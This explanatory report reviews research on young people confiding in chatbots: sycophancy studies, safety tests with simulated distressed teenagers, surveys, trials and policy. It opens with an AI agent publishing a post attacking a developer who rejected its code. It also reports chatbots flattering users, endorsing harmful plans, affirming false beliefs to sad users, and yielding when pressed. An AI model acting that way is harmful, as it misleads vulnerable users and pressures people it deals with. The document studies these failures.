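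MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on software called OpenClaw, had submitted a change to matplotlib's code. An AI agent is a program that can take actions on its own. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Willison (2026) quotes its complaint, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib", and notes that it later posted an apology.

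In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the developer Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then published quotations attributed to him that it later admitted an AI had invented.

It was unclear at first whether a person had told the agent to attack him. The Decoder reports in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* that the agent's owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The owner apologized and said he had neither requested the post nor read it before it appeared. Nobody has confirmed his account.

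The incident has little to do with confiding in ChatGPT. Shambaugh had not told the agent any secrets, and their dispute took place in public. The agent could publish a post attacking him because its owner had given it its own accounts and left it unsupervised. Shambaugh wrote that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked through their websites. "Blackmail" is also a poor description, since the agent had no secret to hold over him. The memo's wording may come from Shambaugh's warning that agents could carry out blackmail in future.

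The case would matter more if young people confided in an agent that could also send messages or post online for them. Hopelab and the Center had better evidence available for the chatbots the memo describes. The court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats had been public for more than a year by July 2026.

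## Can a chatbot give fair and safe advice?

One young woman in the memo has friends who tend to take her side, so she asks ChatGPT whether she is in the wrong. Its answer may also favor her side, partly because it has only her account and partly because companies train chatbots in ways that reward answers that please the user.

### Why an outside opinion can still be biased

A one-sided account would mislead even a fair listener. Suppose a young person and her friend each said five hurtful things in an argument, and she remembers all five of the friend's remarks but only two of her own. A fair listener who believes her will conclude that the friend behaved worse. If the friend tells the story with the opposite gaps, the same listener will side with the friend. The listener reasons fairly from each account but reaches the wrong conclusion both times because the accounts are incomplete.

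She could check for this by describing the argument again in a new chat, as if she were the friend. If ChatGPT supports the writer both times, its first answer is very weak evidence of who was at fault.

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement, adds a second bias. After training a model on large amounts of text, developers refine it, often by showing people two replies to the same message, asking which is better, and adjusting the model to produce more replies like the preferred one. If people chose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 55 times out of 100, that slight preference would, over thousands of comparisons, push the model toward flattery, even when the user is wrong.

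A chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, suggest that raters may unintentionally reward warmth over correctness. They also point to a ChatGPT personality update that OpenAI reversed in 2025 because it had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

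*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human judges. Four came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Anyone can download the other seven, which came from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The researchers gave all 11 models 11,587 messages and counted how often each model explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

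The first 3,027 messages were general requests for advice. People endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so "48% more". The paper's chart suggests this means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. If it means a relative increase, the models were at about 58%, still well above the human rate.

Another 2,000 messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues used only posts in which the voters had ruled against the writer, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by design. The models endorsed the writer's behavior in 51% of cases. In one example reprinted by The Decoder, someone had left trash hanging on a tree because a park had no trash cans. The top human reply explained that visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable"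 and regretted the lack of bins.

The remaining 6,560 messages described harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. The endorsement rate for these was 47%, counting only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model took a side on only 1,432 of the messages, so it explicitly endorsed about one in ten of the 6,560. Some of the other replies may still have encouraged the user, because the researchers found that people often read a neutral answer as approval.

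The comparison also leaves out the young woman's friends, whom she was trying to avoid. Unlike strangers on Reddit, friends have a reason to spare her feelings, so they might agree with her even more often than GPT-4o would. The study shows that chatbots are more lenient than strangers, but it doesn't show that her friends would have given her a fairer answer.

### What agreement does to the person who asks

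Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined being in a conflict described on Reddit, where voters had sided against the person who posted it. They read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or criticized it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either agreeable or critical.

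Participants who received agreeing responses felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and by 25%, or about one point on a seven-point scale, in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize, take the first step or change their behavior, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who received critical responses apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received agreeing ones.

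Yet people rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source 6% to 9% more. They were also about 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions.

No group in the experiments received a neutral reply, and none went without a reply. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them stubborn. The researchers also could not know who had been at fault in the real conflicts. Someone whose partner had treated them badly may have been right not to apologize.

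In the second experiment, agreement had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. People also often described agreeable chatbots as "fair" or "honest", even when the chatbots had only repeated the user's view. If the young woman trusts ChatGPT because it seems neutral, a flattering answer from it may persuade her more than the same words from a friend she knows is biased.

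The participants' average age was 38, so the experiments don't show how strongly teenagers would react. Companies have also replaced many of the models. OpenAI, for example, has moved from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to its GPT-6 series, so the 51% figure may no longer hold. But new models don't remove people's preference for agreement, so developers who rely on ratings still have to correct for it.

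### Are friendlier chatbots less accurate?

Young people in the memo valued replies that sounded understanding. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether training a model to sound that way changes the substance of its answers. They took five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, and trained each on 3,667 replies they had rewritten to sound warmer without changing the content. They then asked the original and warmer versions the same questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

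| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warmer models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 percentage points |
| The question and the user's own wrong answer | 11 percentage points |

The paper's summary gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, larger than the average for plain questions. In an example from the paper, a user writes that they have been feeling down and think the Earth is flat, and the warmer model's reply offers sympathy and then agrees that the Earth is flat.

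When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies, those models did about as well as the original models or better, so training alone did not cause the problem. The warmer models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a standard safety test would probably have missed the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warm and found that the models' answers got worse. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm tone made no difference to how much a reply swayed people's judgment of a conflict, because that study changed only the tone and kept the verdict the same. Kind wording is harmless if the advice is sound, but training a model to use it may also make the model less likely to correct the user.

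Results on factual questions may not apply to quarrels with friends, and companies' own training is more elaborate than this experiment's. But Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that the warmer models also sided with users more in personal conflicts where they should not have. Errors increased most when users sounded sad, which is a concern for emotional support because people who seek it are often sad.

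### What psychologists objected to

Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving cite a Brown University study of chatbots acting as counselors, *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers followed seven trained peer counselors for 18 months. The counselors instructed models to use cognitive behavioral therapy, a common treatment that helps people question unhelpful thoughts, and tried the models on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions based on real counseling transcripts.

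The researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical failing, including religious and gender bias. In one session, a client believed that their father wished they had never been born. A therapist would normally examine that belief, but the chatbot repeated it back as a heavy burden. In another, a client was upset about breaking family rules and hurting their mother, and the chatbot gave advice about self-worth that ignored the family's values. A third client said they felt lonely and depressed, and the chatbot said it could not help and gave no crisis line.

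The psychologists and counselors also objected to phrases such as "I see you" and "I understand", which the study calls deceptive empathy. They argue that these phrases are always false because a program has no experience from which to understand anybody, and that a vulnerable user may come to depend on a relationship that does not exist. People also say "I understand" as a courtesy when they don't. The young man who felt that ChatGPT had been "there with you" describes the effect that the psychologists and counselors worry about, though he does not seem to have been deceived.

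Removing the sympathy altogether would be hard, because the same reviewers criticized chatbots for sounding cold to people in crisis. One wanted a hotline referral to come with "empathy and compassion". A chatbot could perhaps acknowledge that a situation sounds painful without claiming to know how it feels.

The study shows that these failings occur, but not how often, and it included no similar review of human counselors. In Brown University's *New study* (2025), Iftikhar accepts that human therapists can fail in the same ways, but notes that governing boards can hold them to account. The models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.2, were also old, and the sessions ended in October 2024.

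### How chatbots answer distressed teenagers

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), which the memo cites, tested 10 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, companion chatbots and therapy apps. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, posed as three troubled teenagers, each of whom asked the chatbots to support two bad ideas. The ideas included cutting off all human contact for a month, leaving school, dating a teacher and, in veiled terms, suicide.

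Clark reports 19 endorsements out of 60, or 32%, although the study's tables add up to 20. Nine of the 10 chatbots endorsed the month of isolation, and none endorsed drug use. Six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, endorsed only one idea each, and for at least five of those six it was the month of isolation. A companion chatbot called Nomi endorsed five ideas. The memo is therefore right that every chatbot endorsed something harmful, but most of them failed mainly on the month of isolation, which looks like self-care if the reader ignores the girl's depression.

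In this small pilot, Clark chose the chatbots, wrote the scenarios, praised the chatbots during the conversations and pressed them for a clear answer. Several chatbots raised concerns at first but gave way when pressed.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is a much larger test of recent models. It used 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The researchers work at Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, and at Stanford. One of them is Figueroa, the Hopelab fellow who interviewed teenagers about AI.

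Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. One language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another scored the chatbot's replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran each scenario in several versions where, for example, the teenager accepted or refused an offer of help. They ran every version twice, once with no added instructions and once with a hidden instruction that the user was a teenager. This instruction also told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid emotional dependence.

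| What the chatbot failed to do | Without the teen instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together | 43% | 25% |
| Discourage emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Refuse help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Keep romantic and sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Respond to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Respond properly to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The instruction lowered every chatbot's overall failure rate, but it worked best on behavior it named. It did not help chatbots respond to a hint. Even on emotional dependence, most replies only moved from failing the standard to partly meeting it. The share that fully met it rose from about 4% to 18%.

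These rates are higher than the risk in a single conversation because Mock and colleagues counted a failure if a chatbot failed in any of the roughly nine versions of a scenario. In individual conversations without the instruction, chatbots failed about 20% of the applicable criteria when the teenager accepted outside help and 24% when the teenager refused it. With the instruction, they failed about 13% in both cases.

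Without the instruction, overall failure rates varied widely by chatbot, from 14% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is somewhat reassuring because the young people in the memo mostly mentioned ChatGPT, but the researchers tested the models directly, without the extra protections a company may build into its app.

Chatbots still fail more often when users persist, as Clark found. When a simulated teenager objected to a refusal and kept asking, failures rose by about 12 percentage points on diagnosing mental illness and on substance misuse, and by about 10 on medication. With the teen instruction, failures on diagnosis still rose by about 10 points.

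Some models also write out their reasoning before they reply, and it shows that they can identify a warning sign and still not act on it. In one conversation, xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the teenager was still thinking about self-harm, but it did not ask about this in its reply. Models usually skipped a step because the teenager had already refused help. A trained counselor would know when to ask again, though a friend might hold back for the same reason.

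The teenagers were simulated, and no real teenagers checked whether they were believable, although clinicians rated them mostly or very realistic. The automatic scoring is also imperfect. On replies where a criterion applied, the scoring's agreement with most of the clinicians was 0.66, where 1 is perfect. An error of a few points would not change the main pattern, but small differences between chatbots deserve little weight.

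### What has improved since 2025?

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the research, reports that chatbots respond significantly better than earlier models when a teenager says outright that they want to die, though other tests still found serious problems with detecting risk. For *Major AI Chatbots Unsafe for Teen Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots did better on explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but kept failing to recognize other mental health conditions.

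Meta told Education Week (2025) that this test came before important updates, and OpenAI said the test did not reflect all of its safeguards. Updates may well have helped, but the SAFE-Teen results suggest that chatbots still had trouble with indirect signs a year later.

Long conversations are another weakness. In *ChatGPT and Sora Pose Risks to Teens Despite Safety Features*, Common Sense Media's Robbie Torney credits ChatGPT with "meaningful progress" for teenagers but warns that it becomes less safe as a conversation goes on. A teenager who hints at a problem over an hour is therefore more likely to get a bad answer than one who states it in the first message.

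Apps built for therapy do not reliably solve this. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes more than 3,100 exchanges with five such apps and reports that the apps were often no safer than general-purpose chatbots, although it found a safer design among them. Avoiding chatbots may not be enough either, since Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search Poses Unacceptable Risk to Kids* (2026) reports that the AI answers in Google Search repeatedly missed signs that children were in crisis.

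### When the advice is good

Most requests from the memo's participants were much easier to answer well than these scenarios. One woman received the 5-4-3-2-1 exercise at 4 a.m. It is an established technique, and suggesting it didn't require the chatbot to know who was right in an argument or what she had left out, and she would have lost only a few minutes if it failed.

Chatbots seem to give coping advice reliably. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* found that therapy chatbots almost always offered a list of coping skills, and that the leading ones tailored their replies to what the user said. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* combined studies of adolescents and young adults and found small to moderate reductions in depression, anxiety and stress. The effects were largest where the comparison group had only received information,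 an easy standard to beat. Those studies also tested chatbots as planned programs, not as something to turn to on a bad night, and they can't show what months of confiding in ChatGPT would do.

Patience is also an advantage. The soccer player could say the first suggestion had not worked and ask for another without annoying anyone.

The Brown study complicates the case for detailed replies, because its psychologists complained that long ones turned a session into a lecture and left clients little room to find their own answers. That criticism is fair in therapy, where working something out for yourself is often the point. It matters less to a boy who wants to calm down before kickoff. The girl who wanted more depth than her parents offered is somewhere in between, and a chatbot that asked her more questions might help her more than one that gave her more suggestions.

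### Why "it helped" does not settle the matter

Most users in the surveys by RAND and by Surgo Health and The Jed Foundation rated AI as helpful. Those ratings are good evidence of whether some kinds of advice worked. The soccer player, for example, is the best judge of whether he felt calmer.

Users' ratings are poor evidence of fairness. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make up with the other person. To find out whether the young woman received a fair answer about her argument, researchers would also need to hear from the other person, and perhaps ask both a month later whether they were still friends.

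Ratings are even less useful for judging safety, because users can't mark a chatbot down for an omission they didn't notice. If a depressed girl wanted to stay in her room for a month and a chatbot called the plan "mature", as one did in Clark's test, she would probably rate the conversation as very helpful.

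## What does it do to well-being and friendships?

Surveys in the United States and Canada have found that young people who use chatbots for emotional support are, on average, lonelier and more distressed than those who don't. The surveys can't show whether the chatbots contributed to the loneliness or distress. Experiments are better at testing cause, but the main ones studied adults and lasted a month or less.

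### What young people learn from friends

Young people learn to get along with others partly by asking for help, hearing disagreement and making up after a quarrel. Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving wonder which of these abilities might "atrophy" in someone who habitually turns to a chatbot, and whether constant support changes a teenager's idea of a good friend. Their main example is the young adult who grew irritated with friends for replying slowly. They also ask about the effect on friends who are no longer needed for support. A girl whose classmates all take their breakups to ChatGPT, for example, would get less practice at comforting people.

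The best support for this worry comes from research on friendship, not AI. *Adolescent social learning within supportive friendships* (Costello, Pettit and colleagues, 2024) followed 184 people from age 13 to 29, with yearly surveys and observations that included their close friends and romantic partners. For ages 13 to 18, the researchers separated changes within each teenager from lasting differences between teenagers. When a teenager confided a lot one year, the friendship improved more than expected by the next, and when the friendship was especially good, the teenager confided more than expected the following year.

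A cycle like this could also run in reverse. If a boy starts taking his worries to ChatGPT and tells his best friend less, the friendship may become less close, giving him less reason to confide in his friend the following year. The effects might last, since teenagers who confided more also confided more as adults. But the researchers did not assign anyone to confide, so something else, such as a change of school, could have affected both the friendships and the confiding. A boy might also confide in ChatGPT and still tell his friend as much as before.

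Hopelab and the Center cite this study for a broader claim, that asking for help, sharing struggles and repairing relationships after hurtful moments can all strengthen those relationships. The study's main findings are about sharing, not repairing relationships. In a later paper on asking for help, *Support-seeking About Social Relationships with Friends is Associated with Friendship Quality*, Costello, Brehm and colleagues (2025) argue that adolescents learn to seek support by doing it repeatedly with friends. Those who asked friends for support with their relationships also tended to have better friendships. One of the memo's participants switched from a friend to ChatGPT for this kind of support, in this case about conflict with a partner.

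However, support from a friend doesn't always help. In *Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress*, van der Mey-Baijens, Vuijk and colleagues found that a best friend's support was less closely tied to lower distress when the adolescent co-ruminated even moderately. They suggest teaching friends to look for solutions together or to see the problem differently. Two friends who have gone over the same breakup for weeks might benefit if one of them suggested a practical idea, even one from a chatbot.

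### Working out who you are

Hopelab and the Center also worry about identity, since teenagers work out who they are largely among other people. They cite *Dynamics of Identity Development in Adolescence* (Branje, de Moor and colleagues, 2021), a review of research from 2010 to 2020. The review centers on a model in which adolescents explore possibilities, such as careers or kinds of relationship, and commit to some of them, then examine those commitments more closely and either strengthen them or start looking again. Adolescents also form an identity by telling stories that connect their past, present and future. *Adolescent Identity Development in Context* (2021) concludes that identity develops best within good friendships and family relationships where people tell such stories constructively.

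A chatbot can take part in this. A student thinking of quitting the basketball team could discuss the reasons with ChatGPT for an hour, longer than most friends would listen. But ChatGPT wasn't at last season's games. A teammate who was could point out that the student loved playing until the new coach arrived, and the story might then be about the coach rather than basketball.

The review gives some reason not to expect dramatic effects, because identity usually changes modestly during adolescence and most people between 12 and 20 stay in the same broad stage of exploration or commitment. It also suggests that doubt can be useful. In a five-year Dutch study that Branje and colleagues describe, adolescents who questioned their close relationships more than usual one year had stronger commitments the next. A chatbot that quickly talked a teenager out of every doubt might therefore do some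 harm, although nobody had tested this when the review appeared, a year before ChatGPT.

Cindy Liu, a clinical and developmental psychologist at Harvard Medical School, and colleagues there and at Fordham University made a related argument in *JAMA Pediatrics* in April 2026. According to NBC Palm Springs' *The Robot Friend*, they draw on attachment theory, which holds that people get their sense of safety from caregivers and other close family. They warn that AI could replace the interactions in which adolescents develop essential skills. Teenagers who work through their feelings with a program that mostly validates them may struggle to build resilience and empathy. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from using AI for a specific task, such as a math problem.

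The article is a perspective, in which researchers argue from existing theory and evidence, although NBC Palm Springs calls it a study. Their argument applies only where a chatbot replaces a conversation with a person.

### Could chatbots make friendships better?

Hopelab and the Center also ask whether support from chatbots might make young people "more resilient, more sensitive, or more honest with each other". Some participants had used chatbots to plan a difficult conversation or write to a grieving friend. People who are too nervous to raise a problem learn nothing from avoiding it, so a chatbot that helps them start the conversation could give them more practice with people.

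The effect on friendships depends a lot on what the user asks. A young man who has decided to apologize and wants help with the wording will probably apologize, but if he asks ChatGPT whether he owes anyone an apology, its answer may persuade him not to. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreeable chatbots left people less willing to apologize.

He would also learn more from working out what to say than from sending a message ChatGPT wrote. His friend might be equally pleased with either message, but the difference might show when they talked in person. Researchers could test this by having some people rehearse a hard conversation with a chatbot and others prepare alone, then asking the people they talked to how it went.

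### What the surveys found

The Jed Foundation (2026), a charity, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students in 21 American schools and districts between October 2025 and April 2026. It previewed the results in July at a briefing for congressional staff and others. Four in five students used some kind of AI. Nearly a third used it for advice about relationships or solving problems, more than one in ten talked to it for companionship, and nearly three in five had used it when they felt sad, stressed or lonely.

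Students who used AI in any of these ways tended to have poorer mental health, be lonelier and have more history of suicidal thoughts and behavior. The preview doesn't include the size of these differences. JED described the findings as preliminary, and the usage figures quoted from its October report differ from those in the preview, so the exact shares matter less here than the pattern.

The three-in-five figure is hard to interpret. It is almost twice the share who asked for advice, so it may include students who used AI for homework or entertainment while feeling sad. JED also found that middle school students were more likely than high school students to use AI when upset, whereas use for emotional support rose with age in the RAND and Common Sense Media surveys. JED's wording may also explain that difference. JED's sample was not national either. All the schools were enrolled in its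 own programs, and some may have joined because their students were struggling.

A larger Canadian survey found a similar pattern. University of Ottawa researchers questioned 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 between May 2025 and March 2026. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students* reports that 8,408 of them, or 21%, had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or advice about relationships. Those students were more likely to have serious emotional problems, to feel isolated and to doubt that they mattered to others. That doubt resembles the fear of being a burden that the memo's participants described.

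Liu also led a study of American college students, which measured these links more precisely. Neuroscience News' *Young People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support* describes the results for 675 students at two institutions, 18% of whom had used AI for mental health. The researchers estimated how several characteristics changed the odds of using it this way:

| Characteristic | Odds, compared with students without it |
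|---|---|
| Frequent use of AI for any purpose | 11 to 13 times |
| Severe depression | 2.5 times |
| Therapy at some point in their life | 2.2 times |
| Moderate depression | 2.1 times |
| Severe anxiety | 2.0 times |
| Suicidality | 2.0 times |

Twice the odds is a little less than twice the likelihood. If 15% of students without severe anxiety used AI for mental health, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 26%.

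Familiarity with AI mattered far more than distress in whether students turned to it for mental health support. A student who uses ChatGPT every day for essays already has it open when something goes wrong, while a depressed student who never uses it would have to think of it first. AI use in general was not associated with poor mental health among these students. Those who used AI only for other purposes had better mental health than both those who used it for mental health and those who never used it.

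The pattern was different among older people. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* covers 20,847 people with an average age of 47. Daily AI users scored about one point higher on the researchers' scale of depressive symptoms, after adjustment for differences such as age and income. Most daily users used AI for personal purposes, which could include anything from finding recipes to seeking emotional support.

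### Which came first, the distress or the chatbot?

These surveys fit two opposite explanations. Distressed students may turn to chatbots because they need help, or chatbots may make students more distressed, for example by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Both could also be true of the same person, if loneliness leads to more chatbot use, which then makes the loneliness worse.

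The first explanation could produce a large difference by itself. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 students are distressed, and that 30% of them confide in a chatbot, compared with 15% of the other 800. Then 60 of the 180 users would be distressed (33%), compared with 140 of the 820 non-users (17%). Users would be about twice as likely to be distressed even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

Two details suggest that distress often comes before chatbot use. JED asked about students' history of suicidal thoughts, and some of those thoughts probably date from before the students had used a chatbot. In Liu's study, having been in therapy at some point predicted using AI for mental health, but currently being in therapy did not. Many of these students probably needed help before they asked AI for it. Chatbots could still have made some of them worse.

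A third factor could also cause both. For example, a boy whose classmates bully him may become depressed and run out of people to talk to. The same caution applies to Surgo Health's finding that experiences were worse when AI replaced care.

A study published in 2024 provides better evidence on the order of events. Chinese researchers surveyed the same 3,843 adolescents twice, measuring dependence on AI rather than use of AI for emotional support. The share who were dependent rose from 17% to 24% between the surveys. Adolescents with more mental health problems in the first survey tended to be more dependent on AI in the second, but earlier dependence did not predict later mental health problems.

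Wanting to escape problems and wanting company helped explain why troubled adolescents became dependent, while wanting entertainment or practical help did not. This is the clearest evidence from teenagers that distress leads to heavier use of AI. But with only two surveys, the researchers could have missed harm that took longer to appear, and chatbots at the time were much worse at conversation than today's.

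Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, led colleagues there in a study of middle school students that was still awaiting publication in October 2026. Middle schoolers are useful to study because many are only beginning to use chatbots, so researchers have a chance to measure their friendships before the habit forms.

### What randomized trials found

Randomized trials can avoid the problem of direction, and four of them illustrate the strengths and limits of this kind of evidence. Two tested everyday conversation: the 28-day ChatGPT experiment that Shi and colleagues analyzed for changes in whom people wanted to talk to, and the companion chatbot experiment. The other two tested therapy chatbots. Dartmouth College researchers developed Therabot, which writes its own replies, and published their trial in 2025. Woebot, tested in 2017, mostly chose from replies people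 had written in advance.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 981 adults | 28 days | Other kinds of ChatGPT conversation | Little consistent effect of the assigned conversation on loneliness |
| Companion chatbot | 183 adults | 21 days | Word games | No significant overall effect on social health or relationships |
| Therabot | 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder | 4 weeks | A waiting list | Large reduction in depression (0.85 to 0.90) |
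| Woebot | 70 people aged 18 to 28 | 2 weeks | An e-book about depression | Moderate reduction in depression (0.44) |

The last column gives effect sizes, the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. In the Therabot trial, depression scores fell by about 6 points on a 27-point scale among people who used the chatbot and by fewer than 3 among people on the waiting list. The effect sizes were about 0.8 for anxiety and 0.6 to 0.8 for concerns about eating and weight.

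Like the surveys, the ChatGPT trial can't show whether heavier use makes people lonelier, although people often cite it as evidence that chatbots cause loneliness. Participants who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of conversation and whether it took place by text or voice. Participants decided how long to continue past the daily minimum, so those who were already getting lonelier may have kept talking longer.

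The companion chatbot trial had a better comparison, since half the participants used no chatbot. Chatting for ten minutes a day for three weeks did not measurably help or harm people's relationships on average. Those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, and people who badly wanted company were the most likely to see it that way. The average could therefore hide effects on the people who most resemble the memo's loneliest participants. Using a chatbot for several hours a week over years could also have effects that a three-week trial would not reveal.

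### Do the therapy trials apply to ChatGPT?

The Therabot results apply only partly to ChatGPT. The Dartmouth team trained Therabot on conversations based on established therapies, and staff monitored the exchanges so that they could step in if somebody was in danger. Nobody monitors a student's conversations with ChatGPT in this way. ChatGPT also has no treatment plan, so it may suggest a sound exercise one evening and help the same student write a furious message to her roommate the next.

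The waiting list also makes Therabot look better than it would beside another treatment. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while people with a chatbot expect to improve. Woebot was compared with an e-book, and its effect was about half as large as Therabot's. But the two programs and their users were so different that the comparison group can't be the only reason.

The trials do make one of the memo's claims more believable. Coping exercises delivered by a program can help people feel better, and ChatGPT can deliver many of the same exercises. Some participants, such as the soccer player, said that a chatbot's steps calmed them down, and researchers have seen this effect under controlled conditions, at least in adults.

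But a reduction in depression doesn't show what happened to friendships. A student who felt less depressed after a month with Therabot could see more of her friends because she had more energy, or stop calling them because she no longer needed to, and her symptom scores would look the same in both cases.

All four trials enrolled only adults, so they are more relevant to the memo's young adults than to its high school students. For teenagers, the nearest equivalent is the combined studies of adolescents and young adults, which also tested planned programs.

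### How much research covers teenagers?

Very little of the research on adolescents' AI use addresses well-being or friendships. Hopelab commissioned Maheux and other researchers at the University of North Carolina to review every peer-reviewed study on the subject published from 2020 to 2025. They found 82, mostly about education. Less than 15% (12 at most) addressed mental health, and even fewer looked at companionship or social development.

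None of the studies examined AI's effects on the developing brain, the gap that Hopelab emphasizes most. Hopelab argues that the brain systems most active between the ages of 10 and 25 make friends' approval feel good and rejection hurt, and that AI is likely to affect these systems. That is a good reason to study the subject. Still, repeated surveys of a girl and her best friend would be cheaper and faster than brain scans, and they could show whether she has stopped calling her friend, which a scan could not.

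Research speed matters because the chatbots keep changing. One researcher told the North Carolina team that their work was "already outdated and still under review". Researchers also define and measure AI use differently, which makes their results hard to combine. Better records of use would help with that. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) measured how many young Americans use AI apps and for how long, but time in an app doesn't show whether a teenager was writing an essay or describing a panic attack.

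The evidence on each question depends heavily on age:

| Question | Teenagers | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Are people who use AI for emotional support more distressed? | Yes, in JED's and the Ontario surveys | Yes, among college students |
| Does distress lead to heavier use? | Probably, from the Chinese study | Plausible, from the college students' past therapy |
| Can chatbots built for therapy reduce symptoms? | Probably, by a small to moderate amount | Yes, over a few weeks |
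| Do everyday conversations with chatbots make people lonelier? | Not tested in these trials | No clear average effect within a month |
| Does regular use change what people expect of friends? | Unknown | Unknown |

The last question worries Hopelab and the Center most, and users can only partly answer it. Someone who has become less patient may not notice, or may think their friends have become slower to reply. Researchers would also have to talk to users' friends and ask, among other things, whether they still feel needed.

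## What could parents, companies and lawmakers do?

Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving end their memo by saying they want AI to "complement, not compete with, real human connection", and want families, schools, community groups and mental health services to have the resources to be there when a young person reaches out. They warn that if adults only limit chatbots, young people may lose a source of support and get nothing better in return. They don't endorse or oppose any law, or say what better human support would cost.

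The closest evidence somewhat supports their warning. After the well-being app Ash left the British market, more of the former users surveyed sought no support than relied mainly on friends, family or a partner, though few of those surveyed were under 25.

Better human support would also help some participants more than others. Hopelab and the Center want people to be "more validating", but that would not have helped the woman who already thought her friends were too quick to take her side.

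### Sudden dangers and slow ones

Figueroa, the doctor and Hopelab fellow who interviewed teenagers about AI, argued in June 2026 that lawmakers were focusing on acute dangers, such as chatbots that encourage suicide or sexual conduct. Figueroa thinks the long-term risk of emotional and social dependence deserves equal attention.

Dependence is harder to legislate against than harmful messages. If a chatbot tells a teenager how to hurt himself, a court can read the message. But a girl who asks ChatGPT about every quarrel for two years, and stops asking her friends, may never receive a reply that looks harmful.

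Figueroa opposes a complete ban and instead wants lawmakers to require companies to design chatbots that make dependence less likely, sound less certain when they give social advice, and encourage users to talk to parents, friends, teachers or professionals. Figueroa also suggests mandatory lessons on which advice not to trust. Telling teenagers that a chatbot isn't human would achieve little, because most of them already know.

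Later in June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) quotes Curtis on the danger of "unhealthy emotional dependence". In September and October, California and New York passed laws that address dependence.

### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction often begin with children who have died. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a chatbot law in October 2026, she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide. Hochul said the boy had told a chatbot about his intentions but had not told his parents, and that the chatbot had encouraged him (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana, a Colorado girl who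 began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

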